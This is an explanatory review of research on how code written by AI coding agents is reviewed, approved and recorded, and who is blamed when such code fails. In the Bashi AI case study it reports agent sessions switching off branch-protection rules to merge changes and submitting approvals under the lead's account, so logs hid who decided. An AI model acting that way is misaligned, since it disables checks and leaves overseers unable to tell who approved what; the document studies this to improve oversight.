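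The verified fixes are stronger evidence on this point, because the people and the model had to connect each fix to a particular earlier change. But all of these comparisons are also weakened by the fact that developers choose what to give an agent. If they mostly give agents small, well-defined tasks, agents' code should have fewer defects than people's, and an equal rate would suggest that agents do worse on similar work. If they give agents the tedious work in code that everyone avoids, a higher rate might be due mostly to the work and not the agents.

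The evidence is also ageing. Apart from Xia and Miller's, these studies use pull requests from late 2024 to late 2025, and developers have since moved to much more capable agents. Claude Code, for example, accounted for only 459 of the 33,596 agent pull requests that Kraishan examined. The figures describe how projects handled early agents and may not apply to current ones.

Some researchers have asked instead how long agent code lasts, on the theory that projects soon rewrite or delete bad code. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman and Shihab, 2026) found that agent code went unmodified for longer than human code in the same projects. In the later study, Rahman and colleagues analysed the same projects in 88 ways, for example by counting lines or whole pull requests. Half of the analyses covered agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot. Code from these agents lasted longer than human code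 in 24 analyses and for less time in one, with no clear difference in the other 19. For Devin, 40 of the 44 analyses found no clear difference. A single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines, so the estimate for Devin depended heavily on whether that request counted as one change or as 36,537 lines.

Code can go unchanged for reasons other than quality. Sawada and colleagues found that files created by agents received about half as many commits in their first month as files created by people. They suggest that the agents' files may have been stable, but also that some may have gone unused, or that developers may have avoided maintaining code they found hard to understand.

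## Who reviews the code that agents write?

The pharmacy's change got two reviews before the merge, one from an agent and a hasty one from a colleague. Many agent-written changes in public projects get less review than that. Some researchers have found that most agents' pull requests receive no review, while others have found that people now review agents' changes about as often as they review each other's. These findings come from real counts, but the counts cover different projects and define review differently.

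### Which projects, and which changes?

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and another 22.7% had reviews only from other agents. People visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

Those requests come from AIDev, a public data set used in many studies of agents. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) used the same requests and found that 21,799 of them, or 65%, came from OpenAI's Codex. An overall rate from this data set therefore mostly describes how projects handled Codex's requests in 2025.

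The choice of projects matters even more. When Duma and colleagues compared requests within the same projects, people took part in 30.1% of agents' requests and 30.8% of people's. By subtraction, people took part in only about 10% of agents' requests in the other projects. The low overall figure is therefore due in large part to projects that rarely record any human review of agents' work, and it does not show that a typical team exempts agents' work from human review.

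However, about 26% of the comments people made on agents' requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 2% of their comments on people's requests. Someone who writes such an instruction is taking part in the work but may not be evaluating it.

These figures also include requests that projects rejected or ignored. An ignored request gets no review, but it can't harm anyone because its code is never merged. A better measure for questions of responsibility is how many changes were merged into the shared code without a person looking at them.

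### One set of changes, three averages

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) counted only merged changes, in 2,860 projects that had received pull requests from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, while the share for people's changes had held steady at about 14%.

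That rate pools all the changes, so projects with more changes count more. The result can be very different if each project counts equally. Suppose one large project merges 900 agent changes and leaves 45 of them unreviewed, while eight small projects merge ten each, and five of those review everything and three review nothing. The table compares this invented case with the real figures.

| Share of merged changes with no human review | Invented case | Agents' changes | People's changes |
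|---|---|---|---|
| All changes pooled | 7.7% | Over 50% in mid-2025, about 12% in February 2026 | About 14% |
| Average of the projects' rates | 33.9% | 34.5% over the whole period | 30.5% over the whole period |
| Median project | 0% | Near 0% every month | Near 0% every month |

The pooled rate is the chance that a randomly chosen change went in unreviewed, which is what matters to people who depend on the software. The average across projects is better for studying how teams behave. In the real data it also includes the early months, when review of agents' changes was rarest, so it cannot show how often changes went unreviewed by 2026.

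Because the median is near zero, most of the unreviewed changes must come from a minority of projects. In May 2025, 34% of the projects with agent changes merged all of them without review, and by February 2026 that had fallen to 13%. Some projects may have begun reviewing. The rate could also have fallen without any team changing its habits, if more careful projects started using agents later.

Skipping review can also be deliberate. Among projects that merged some changes unreviewed, agents' changes went unreviewed 69% of the time for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. The rates for people's changes varied much less. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects chose which agent changes to check by how risky they seemed.

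### Does the person who gave the instructions count?

In all these rates, a change counts as reviewed if any person took part in the discussion on its page, even the developer who had invoked the agent. Agarwal and colleagues also separated the cases by who took part, again averaging across projects.

| People who took part in the discussion | Agents' merged changes | People's merged changes |
|---|---|---|
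| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the developer who invoked the agent or wrote the change | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the agent counts as the author, a review by the developer who invoked it is independent, and 65.5% of agents' changes had an independent reviewer, compared with 48.0% of people's. If the agent is only a tool, that developer was checking their own work, and the figure for agents' changes drops to 25.4%. Someone could therefore use the same records to claim that independent review has become more common or that it has roughly halved.

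A developer who reads an agent's code carefully may well catch an error that the agent introduced, because they did not write the code and have no attachment to it. They are much less likely to catch an error in their own instructions. In the original pharmacy case, the engineer had chosen the matching rule herself, so she would have found nothing wrong by comparing the code with her instructions. If the agent had chosen the rule, her reading would have been a real check, though she would still have been primed to see what she had asked for.

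Only a second person can review the change from outside the task, and investigators can also ask that person why it seemed safe. The lower figure is therefore more useful for judging responsibility, even though it doesn't count the thorough checks some developers make of their agents' work.

Agarwal and colleagues found the gap when they compared agents' and people's changes within 1,553 individual projects, so careless projects using more agents can't be the whole explanation. But the size of the gap again depends on the method. When they left out unreviewed changes and looked at each project month by month, about half of the project-months had no changes that only the developer who invoked the agent had examined.

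Yoshioka and colleagues found that 77.5% of agents' merged changes, and 57.6% of people's, were merged by the same account that submitted them. Many of the agent cases were probably developers merging changes they had asked for, rather than agents merging their own work, since Codex usually works under a developer's login. The measure also misses developers who merge changes they requested from Devin, because Devin has a separate account.

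Someone who merges their own change may still have had it reviewed independently. The pharmacy engineer merged hers after her colleague had approved it. People merged more than half of their own changes too, so the practice is ordinary, and only the difference between the two rates suggests that agents' changes get less outside attention.

### Do reviewers become less careful over time?

Even if more changes get a review, the reviews may become less thorough. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

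In the same projects, the approval rate for people's changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone. The typical size of agents' changes hardly varied, so smaller changes do not explain why reviewers approved more of them.

Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. They argue that reviewers with good reasons for their increased trust would approve more but inspect just as closely, whereas the reviewers who began approving more also commented less. That argument is weak because comments are better evidence of what reviewers objected to than of how closely they read. Yoshioka and colleagues found that each additional reviewer comment slightly lowered the odds of merging an agent's change and slightly raised the odds of merging a person's, so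 comments on agents' changes may often be a sign of trouble. A reviewer who reads every line and finds less to object to will also approve more and comment less. The agents were updated during those months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code had improved.

A follow-up study of the same reviewers makes habituation a less certain explanation. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) found that their comments had not become vaguer. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of people's reviews and 17.5 in the last, and the share containing a suggestion, a question or a block of code barely changed, from 73% to 71%. These figures cannot show how carefully reviewers read the changes they didn't comment on.

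This trend is compatible with the one Agarwal and colleagues found, in which unreviewed merges became rarer, although they describe the two as opposite. Yu's team studied reviews that took place, through July 2025, while Agarwal's team checked whether any review took place and followed the projects into 2026. A project could start reviewing all its agents' changes while each reviewer spent less effort on them. Neither study measured the share of catchable defects that reviewers caught, which would settle the matter.

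### Reading that leaves no trace

Duma and colleagues count a change as unreviewed if a maintainer reads it closely, finds nothing wrong and merges it without commenting, because it looks the same in the record as a change that nobody read. The record would also miss a developer reading through the code on their own computer before opening the pull request. But the study does count a comment that says only "lgtm", for "looks good to me", as human review.

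Reading the records by hand tells us only a little more about how agents' code was reviewed. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 364 merged agent changes from popular projects, excluding those that only bots had reviewed. In 79.1% of them, no reviewer visibly asked for a revision or made one. In 7.7%, the agent acted on reviewers' feedback, and in another 7.7%, reviewers corrected the code themselves. The rest were unclear. The 79.1% must include code that was fine as submitted, but we can't tell from the records how much.

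Rejections also leave gaps in the record. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejected changes and found no visible reason for the rejection in 33.1% of them. Whoever rejected those changes presumably had a reason, but it isn't in the log. For an investigator, this is the same problem as the telephone call in the pharmacy case.

These studies therefore give a lower limit on how often people look at agents' code, but they show almost nothing about how well people review it. An approval without comments doesn't show this either, especially since agents can now submit approvals too.

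### Approving code without understanding it

Surveys can capture some of what the records leave out, though they depend on respondents' honesty and memory. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Half agreed that they sometimes approved agent code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Forty-six percent worried about being held responsible for code that they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs.

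The survey asked whether this happened, not how often, so it does not show that half of all approvals are uninformed. The sample was also unusual. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid survey site, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had apparently rushed or failed basic checks. Still, developers have little reason to falsely admit this, and if embarrassment affected the answers, it probably lowered the figure.

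Half of these developers also said that they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, but people can read code carefully without fully understanding it. An eye-tracking study cited in *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) found that people gave AI-generated code less visual attention. However, more attention might not solve the difficulties that developers described in Wu's survey. Just over half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 55% had difficulty with changes that were large or covered several files.

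When asked how they reviewed agent-written code, only 21% of respondents said they relied on another developer. This fits the repository evidence that the person who invoked the agent is often the only one to examine its work. However, half said they required additional human review for high-risk changes.

Someone who reads the code carefully may also miss what the agent did while producing it, because an agent can delete data or open a file of passwords without any sign of it in the diff. Among the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely, and only 20% of all respondents kept or checked a log of such actions. The pharmacy engineer had set her agent to accept every step automatically, so she relied entirely on the review of the finished code.

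### A duty to colleagues or to oneself

Some of the effort people put into code review comes from knowing that a colleague will judge them. In *Engagement in Code Review*, Alami, Cassee and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to this motive when the reviewer is an AI. Twenty software engineers each submitted code they had written and received written reviews from two or three other participants, as well as a review from ChatGPT. The researchers then asked the engineers about both experiences.

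The engineers described accountability for the code as a duty they shared with their peers when humans reviewed it, but as a matter of their own professional standards when ChatGPT did. They also found ChatGPT's feedback easier to take emotionally, partly because it was always polite, though it could take more mental effort to work through. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* suggests that the shared duty is lost because an AI reviewer cannot offer the social approval through which a team comes to feel that code belongs to all of them.

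A private standard depends on the individual and nobody else can enforce it, though it may be as demanding as a shared one. In Bovens's terms, the engineers still had accountability as a virtue but had lost part of it as a mechanism. An engineer with high standards would probably submit the same code either way, but a tired one no longer has to face a colleague who will notice careless work.

The study was small, relied on what people said, and concerned code written by people, so it supports a claim about AI reviewers more than one about AI authors. The pharmacy engineer used AI both to write the code and to review it. Developers in another survey were uneasy about that combination. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) asked 100 developers at five companies how they expected review to change. One predicted that "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated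 it". Many expected AI to do the routine checks first, with people still responsible for the result.

### Who bears the cost of review?

Someone with an agent can produce a large pull request in minutes and leave other people to work out what it is for and whether it is safe. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, and 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The developers in Dorner's study spent a median of about three hours a week on review; 47% expected to spend more within five years, and 23% expected to spend less.

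A pull request can be correct and still take a lot of work to review if it arrives without a reason for the change, evidence of testing or anyone who will maintain the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls these gaps "reviewability debt", because reviewers have to supply whatever the contributor left out. It cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

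Before reviewing AI-written code, two thirds of the practitioners surveyed wanted it to pass its automatic tests, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain it. Even when refactored code had passed its tests, 52.3% were likely to accept it without further explanation if a person had written it, but only 19.7% if an agent had. Rahman and colleagues point out that the survey always asked about the human version first, which may have exaggerated the difference.

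Such demands return some of the work to the contributor, but they can also burden newcomers who have done nothing wrong. Several practitioners said they had stopped writing long, educational comments on requests that looked like unedited AI output. A beginner who used an agent and understood the result may therefore get a checklist instead of a detailed explanation. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 294 projects which estimated that AI-generated contributions had lowered the merge rate for one-time contributors by about 18%.

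If reviewers don't take the time to understand the code, whoever maintains it later may have to. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 3,100 blog articles and Reddit discussions to build a theory of how agents affect review, and found many developers worried about this. One wrote, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". These are opinions rather than measurements, but the concern is plausible because reading a change closely is one of the main ways that someone other than its author learns how the code works. At the pharmacy, neither the engineer nor her colleague had read all nine hundred lines carefully, so whoever had to repair the job after the accident would have been the first to read them that way.

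## What does a recorded approval prove?

The colleague approved the pharmacy's pull request after scrolling through only part of the diff. The recorded approval would look the same if he had read every line. In an example from GitHub's documentation, the record of a review includes the account that submitted it, the exact version of the code it applies to (identified by its latest commit), its state, such as an approval or a request for changes, and the time. Reviewers can also add a message, but they often leave it empty.

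These fields can settle some disputes. If the engineer had added a commit after the approval, the recorded revision would show that the colleague never approved that commit. But GitHub doesn't store who decided to approve, what that person read or whether they understood it. An approval proves only that someone or something with access to an account approved a particular version at a particular time.

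### Approvals before coding agents

This gap is older than AI agents. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) cite several earlier studies of code review at large companies. In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that 14% concerned defects and 29% suggested improvements to the code. Sadowski and colleagues found that more than 80% of changes at Google went through at most one round of comments, and that developers committed 70% of changes within a day of sending them for review.

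The reviewers may have been careful, but careful and careless approvals looked alike in the record. The difference may matter, because in three open-source projects McIntosh and colleagues found more defects after release in components whose changes had received little discussion.

At least a person had submitted the approvals in those studies. With coding agents, even that is uncertain.

### Seventy-one approvals at Bashi AI

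Bashi AI is a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' confidential financial documents for credit funds. In autumn 2026 it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. Companies are expected to test and approve changes in a controlled way. SOC 2 does not require a second reviewer, but Bashi chose to use approvals by someone other than the author as its evidence. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026), the company's technical lead, investigated what those approvals could prove.

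The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code at once. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' changes and relayed approvals, and another ran the merges. No agent had its own GitHub account, so these sessions used Manji's. To approve an engineer's change, a session usually ran a script that confirmed the automatic tests had passed on the latest revision, then submitted an approval as Manji.

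For every change merged between 21 July and 16 October, Manji checked GitHub's records for evidence that, before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the final revision and the required tests had started and passed on that same revision. GitHub can enforce these rules, but Manji checked separately in case it had not. The team's agents had merged some changes without this evidence, either before 3 October (sometimes after switching the rules off) or on branches the rules did not cover.

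From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding routine bot updates, met both conditions. But for 71 of them (27%), the only approval was one that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change also carried markers of an agent that one of the engineers had used. GitHub recorded these 57 merges as one person approving another's work, although one agent had worked on the code and another had submitted the approval.

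Manji made the decision on some of the 71 changes and a session passed it on; on others, Manji left the decision to a session with instructions to look for faults. Nobody recorded which changes were which, so nobody can now say who decided any of them. By the end of the study, 43 had reached the live product, where Manji expects an auditor would take their approvals for the technical lead's own.

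### What the transcripts added

Manji could not have learned any of this from GitHub's records alone. Claude Code saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer and deletes it after about 30 days. Manji still had more than 2,000 transcripts, going back to 14 September, and searched them for commands that approved or merged a change. Manji matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub, allowing ten minutes for a direct command and four hours for a script that waited for tests. In a hand check of 15 approvals and 15 merges, the only error was a merge matched to a command that someone had already stopped, when a later agent command had performed it.

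The transcripts showed that an agent had reviewed the change and then issued a command. GitHub's records showed which account the agent had used, and when. Neither could show whether Manji had read the change or made the decision.

The other 192 merges had an engineer's approval, but they are not a reliable sample of human review either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers. One engineer reported that review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided what to post. The two engineers gave 3 and 4 out of 5 to the statement that they had read and understood every changed line.

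Even the fields GitHub does store can mislead. Bashi had set GitHub to cancel an approval whenever a new commit changed the revision, and this happened 106 times between 28 September and 16 October. Often the new commit only brought the branch up to date. The same engineer said that reapproving such a change took "close to zero effort". An approval can therefore be recorded seconds before the merge, for the exact revision that was merged, even though any careful reading happened the day before on a different revision.

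The record of an approval can also omit its conditions. The engineer approved two agent-built changes on condition that someone fixed a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged through Manji's account before anyone had met the condition.

Bashi is one company with a three-person team, and its approval rule had been fully in force for only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, manages the two engineers who answered the questions, and wrote the paper with Claude's help. Outsiders cannot repeat the matching because client confidentiality keeps the transcripts private. Readers therefore can't use the 27% to estimate how often this happens elsewhere. But the finding is more believable because it is awkward for Manji, and a single case is enough to show that a team can follow its approval rule every time and still not know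 who approved what.

It also casts doubt on what researchers can learn from public projects, where they rarely have transcripts. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the history of 29,585 agent pull requests. Among tools whose agents started at least 96% of the pull requests, automated accounts merged fewer than 0.1%. They conclude that people kept control of merging, but they counted an account as an agent only if GitHub labelled it a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude". By that method, most of the merges that Manji's sessions ran would count as human. Chung and Hassan do point out that when automation merges a change, the log records what carried out the merge but not who decided on it. At Bashi, the log also didn't show who had decided on merges made under a person's name.

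### Who wrote the change?

An investigator may also want to know where the code came from, particularly whether an agent wrote it. The usual evidence is the co-author line in the commit message. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) explains that Git, the system that stores the commits, does not authenticate these lines. Anyone can add one to a commit they wrote by hand. The lines can also disappear when a team combines a pull request's commits into one, as many do when merging.

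Much of this evidence can be missing even if nobody is hiding anything. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which language models translated a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. The models generated all the code in the project's 2,778 commits, but only 28.4% of the commits named an agent as author or co-author. The rest appear under people's names with no sign of an agent. At Bashi, 428 of the 786 merged pull requests came from Manji's account without a marker. Manji could look for the command that opened the request in 342 of these cases, and in 330 of them an agent session had issued it.

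This information is hard to recover afterwards. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, hid the markers and tested whether software could pick out the agents' commits. The best clues were long commit messages and the size of the change, and the code itself helped much less. Claude Code's typical message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people's. But only about 6% of the commits were marked as an agent's, so even a fairly good detector raised many false alarms. At best, a third of the commits it flagged were marked. Some of the others may have been unmarked agent work, but no one can check. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that tools need to record an agent's part at the time of the commit.

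Even perfect provenance records would show only who wrote the code. If every commit at Bashi had listed the agent that wrote it, the 71 approvals would still have looked like Manji's.

### A duty to check and no record of checking

Farrag and Saber compared what the makers of coding tools promise, require and record. They collected 121 documents, mostly in August 2026: the documentation of four coding agents, GitHub's descriptions of its own controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They divided the work into nine steps, from assigning a task to putting the result into service, and asked up to five questions about each. The table applies these five questions to the colleague's approval in the pharmacy case.

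| Dimension | Question | The colleague's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who may act? | Someone with permission, other than the engineer |
| Execution | Who acted, and under which identity? | The colleague, under his own account |
| Verification | Who has to check, and does anything compel the check? | The colleague has to approve, but nothing makes him read |
| Consequence | Whom do the provider's terms make responsible for the output? | Usually the user, here the company |
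| Record | What evidence remains? | Account, revision, state and time |

Several providers' terms make the user responsible for checking an agent's output. Farrag and Saber found no document describing a record that would show the user had done so. GitHub and the tools instead record that an action took place, such as a commit or an approval.

Farrag and Saber first sorted checks into those a product enforces, those it only recommends and those its documentation never mentions. One product did not fit, because it enforced a check that no person performed. They therefore asked separately whether the product requires the check before continuing and whether a person performs it.

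| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
|---|---|---|
| The product waits for the check | A required approval from a colleague | Required automatic tests, or an agent that approves low-risk changes |
| The product does not wait | Written advice to review code before merging it | An agent that comments on every pull request |

A product that requires a person to check the work may enforce only a click, although this requirement sounds like the strongest of the four. By default, GitHub holds back certain automated jobs on its own agent's pull requests until someone with the right permission clicks a button. Its documentation tells that person to read the code first, but the button works even if they haven't.

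The product that did not fit came from Cursor, a company that sells a code editor and coding agents. The product estimates how risky a change is and approves it if the risk is below a level the customer has set. Cursor's terms make the customer responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions. This is compatible with automatic approval, since people can delegate a check and still be responsible for it. But Farrag and Saber argue that nobody can tell from the resulting approval whether a person or the product evaluated the change.

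Farrag and Saber think Cursor's product is new because it both examines a change and approves it. Older bots also approved changes, but only by applying a fixed rule, for example that an update was minor and its tests had passed. Automatic tests examined the change itself but didn't issue approvals.

Farrag and Saber relied on companies' documentation, which may not match what a product does or how teams use it. It is also easy to overlook a sentence in 121 documents. They first listed eight things as undocumented, and other readers then found documentation for five of them. The claim that nothing records the user's check still held after rereading, but Farrag and Saber advise readers to keep that error rate in mind.

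Farrag and Saber also go too far when they infer from GitHub's audit log for organisations that after seven months nobody could establish who had endorsed a change. The log keeps review events for 180 days and does not distinguish an approval from a comment. But GitHub also stores each review's state with the pull request, where Manji found it. An investigator could look there, though she would still learn only which account had approved.

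### When Copilot approves

On 1 September 2026, two weeks after Farrag and Saber had collected most of their documents, GitHub began to let its AI reviewer, Copilot, approve changes as well as comment on them. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot's approval can count towards the number a repository requires. If a repository requires only one approval, a team could merge a change that no second person has looked at.

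The feature is off by default, and GitHub describes it as a preview. Administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organisation or a repository, and can limit it to certain files. Smith (2026) suggests in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* that a team might let Copilot approve documentation but leave anything that handles payments to people. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's. Even with the feature off, every Copilot review includes an opinion on whether the change is ready, but that opinion does not count as an approval. A human reviewer who sees it first is in the same position as the pharmacy colleague with his clean report.

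A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to changes written by bots, including its own coding agent. The rules that Farrag and Saber collected in August required a person to review and merge that agent's work. But *AgenTag* (2026) points out that agents' work can arrive under developers' names, and GitHub can't apply a rule about agents' changes to one that appears to be a person's.

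In one respect, a Copilot approval is better evidence than the 71 approvals at Bashi, because it is not presented as coming from a member of the team. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes a November update that explicitly labels Copilot's reviews and comments in the data other programs can read. That data also includes how much effort a review used and which instructions Copilot reported as sources for a comment. Copilot's summary lists the files it did not review and why. The colleague had skipped most of the diff, but his approval included no such information.

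Since September, Copilot has also marked its own review comments as resolved when it finds that a new commit addresses them, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). At Bashi, GitHub blocked a merge until every review comment was resolved. Under a rule like that, Copilot could raise a problem, judge the fix and remove the block, and its own approval might then meet the last requirement for the merge.

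Smith objects that Copilot cannot be accountable as a human reviewer can, but the people who turned the feature on can at least explain that choice. An investigator would need to know who changed the setting, when, and which files it covered at the time of the merge. On Bashi's GitHub plan, Manji could see only the current rules for protected branches and had to piece together the earlier ones from the team's change log and the transcripts.

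### What a better record would hold

Manji first recommends giving agents their own accounts and letting only people approve changes. Separate accounts are not enough, because on GitHub the permission that lets an agent open a pull request also lets it submit a review. A team can get around this by requiring approval from a code owner and listing only people in the file that names the owners of each part of the code. Agents can then still comment, but their approvals don't count. Only people should be able to change these rules, since otherwise an agent could turn them off.

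The record should also name the person who decided. A line such as "approved on Manji's instructions" is weak evidence if an agent can write it. Manji suggests a channel that agents cannot use, and the simplest is for the person to approve from an account that no agent can operate. In the version of the pharmacy case where the manager overruled the colleague by telephone, she could have entered the decision under her own name. The colleague could then have recorded his objection instead of an approval he did not believe in.

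The third thing missing from an approval is the evidence behind it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, apparently the same ones who had reported growing review queues. For AI-written changes, 55.2% considered their own reasoning through critical cases sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. They relied less on test coverage for AI-written changes, and twice as many would pause a review because it was unclear who owned the change (29.3%, against 14.6%). These are self-reports, but they suggest that reviewers notice what the record lacks. Rahman and colleagues recommend that tools keep an agent's claims about a change separate from evidence that a person has validated.

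A record of a check that others can repeat is more useful evidence than a reviewer's statement that they read the change carefully. Both engineers at Bashi said that their reviews had mattered most when they tested a change against something outside the diff. One of them ran an agent's new test five times and saw it fail three times, though it had passed in the automatic run. A record of that check could include the command, the revision and the five results, so anyone who doubted it could run the test again.

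For the pharmacy change, in the version with the telephone call, the difference might look like this:

| Question | What the pull request held | What a better record would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the code? | The engineer's name | An agent's account, and the engineer who gave it the task |
| Who decided to release it? | The colleague's approval | The manager, over the colleague's objection |
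| What had they examined? | Nothing | The colleague read the matching rule; nobody tested it on real patient records |
| Which version did this cover? | The final revision | The final revision |

Farrag and Saber describe the objection that reading leaves no natural trace, and that a compulsory review form would show only that somebody had filled it in. This is a fair objection to a box marked "I have read every line", which the colleague could have ticked as quickly as he approved. It is weaker against evidence that someone else can reproduce, or against an admission that nobody ran a particular test.

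The proposals are also largely untried. Three days after the study ended, Bashi's agents were still working through Manji's account, though Manji planned to separate them before the audit. Even if the pharmacy had kept the fuller record, that record would not have proved that the colleague or the manager understood the danger. But investigators would have known to question the manager first, and could have asked her why she released the job without testing it on real patients' records.

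## Who is held responsible when jointly written work fails?

A better record would have shown that the pharmacy's manager released the job over her colleague's objection, but someone would still have to decide who should be held responsible for the patient's injury. The patient's family and the newspapers would form an opinion, the contract with the agent's supplier would already assign some of the responsibility, and a court might have to rule on the rest. These judgments often differ on who is responsible.

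### The nearest human

The public often blames the person closest to the machine. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, which still looks faultless while its operator takes the blame.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the reactor core, and the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse,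 but she objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, and one of them had raised the plane's nose when he needed to lower it. Airbus was replacing that type of sensor but had not yet done so on this plane. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if a handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have malfunctioned by that standard.

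A coding agent's supplier can create a similar situation by warning users that the output may be wrong and telling them to check it. If the agent then writes a dangerous matching rule and the reviewer misses it, the agent has worked as described, and only the reviewer has failed to follow the instructions.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error that its technicians could not see. When the press blamed the computer, nearly two years had passed since the first overdose, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones to form mostly immediately after a highly publicised accident. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver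 might face charges. Two months later, a preliminary federal report found that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that its built-in automatic braking had been off.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. The term "crumple zone" fits a person only to the extent that their control was limited. The pharmacy colleague could have read the matching rule and withheld his approval, so calling him a crumple zone would excuse him too easily unless his workload made a proper reading impossible. The term fits him much better in the version where the manager overruled him by telephone and the log recorded the decision under his name.

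### Sharing the blame with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four experiments on how people divide blame when they don't know who caused a failure. Participants read about a bank's loan-processing team made up of either two people or a person and an AI system. They learned that an audit had found the team responsible for an error, but not which member had made it. They then divided responsibility on a slider, where 100 placed all of it on the person and 50 split it evenly. For teams of two people, the slider measured the share assigned to the participant or to the first employee.

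| Participants | The team's error | Person judged | Share with a human teammate | Share with an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 602 | Falsified client finances | An employee | 51.4 | 64.6 or 65.6 |
| (same experiment) | Wrong file numbers | An employee | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 296 | Loans that clients could not repay | Oneself | 48.5 | 58.9 |
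| 601 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 45.3 | 55.6 |
| (same experiment) | Discriminatory lending | An employee | 55.1 | 64.1 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the person 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. This was true even when participants imagined themselves in the team, although people usually try to avoid blame. The paper gives two slightly different averages for the falsified finances.

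The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose how it acts. In the second experiment, participants also rated which teammate had more autonomy, and they rated the employee higher when the other teammate was an AI. This difference statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which responsibility rose on average, so something else must explain the rest. The researchers measured perceived autonomy instead of varying it, and did so only after participants had assigned responsibility, so some people may have decided that the employee was to blame and then rated him as more autonomous to match. The later experiments did not support two rival explanations: that working with AI threatens people's self-worth, and that people blame an AI less because it seems to have less of a mind.

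All the cases were imaginary and involved bank loans, and nobody faced any consequences for accepting blame. The researchers did not preregister the experiments, that is, publicly commit to their predictions and analysis beforehand. The slider offered only two parties, so participants could not assign responsibility to the bank or the AI's supplier.

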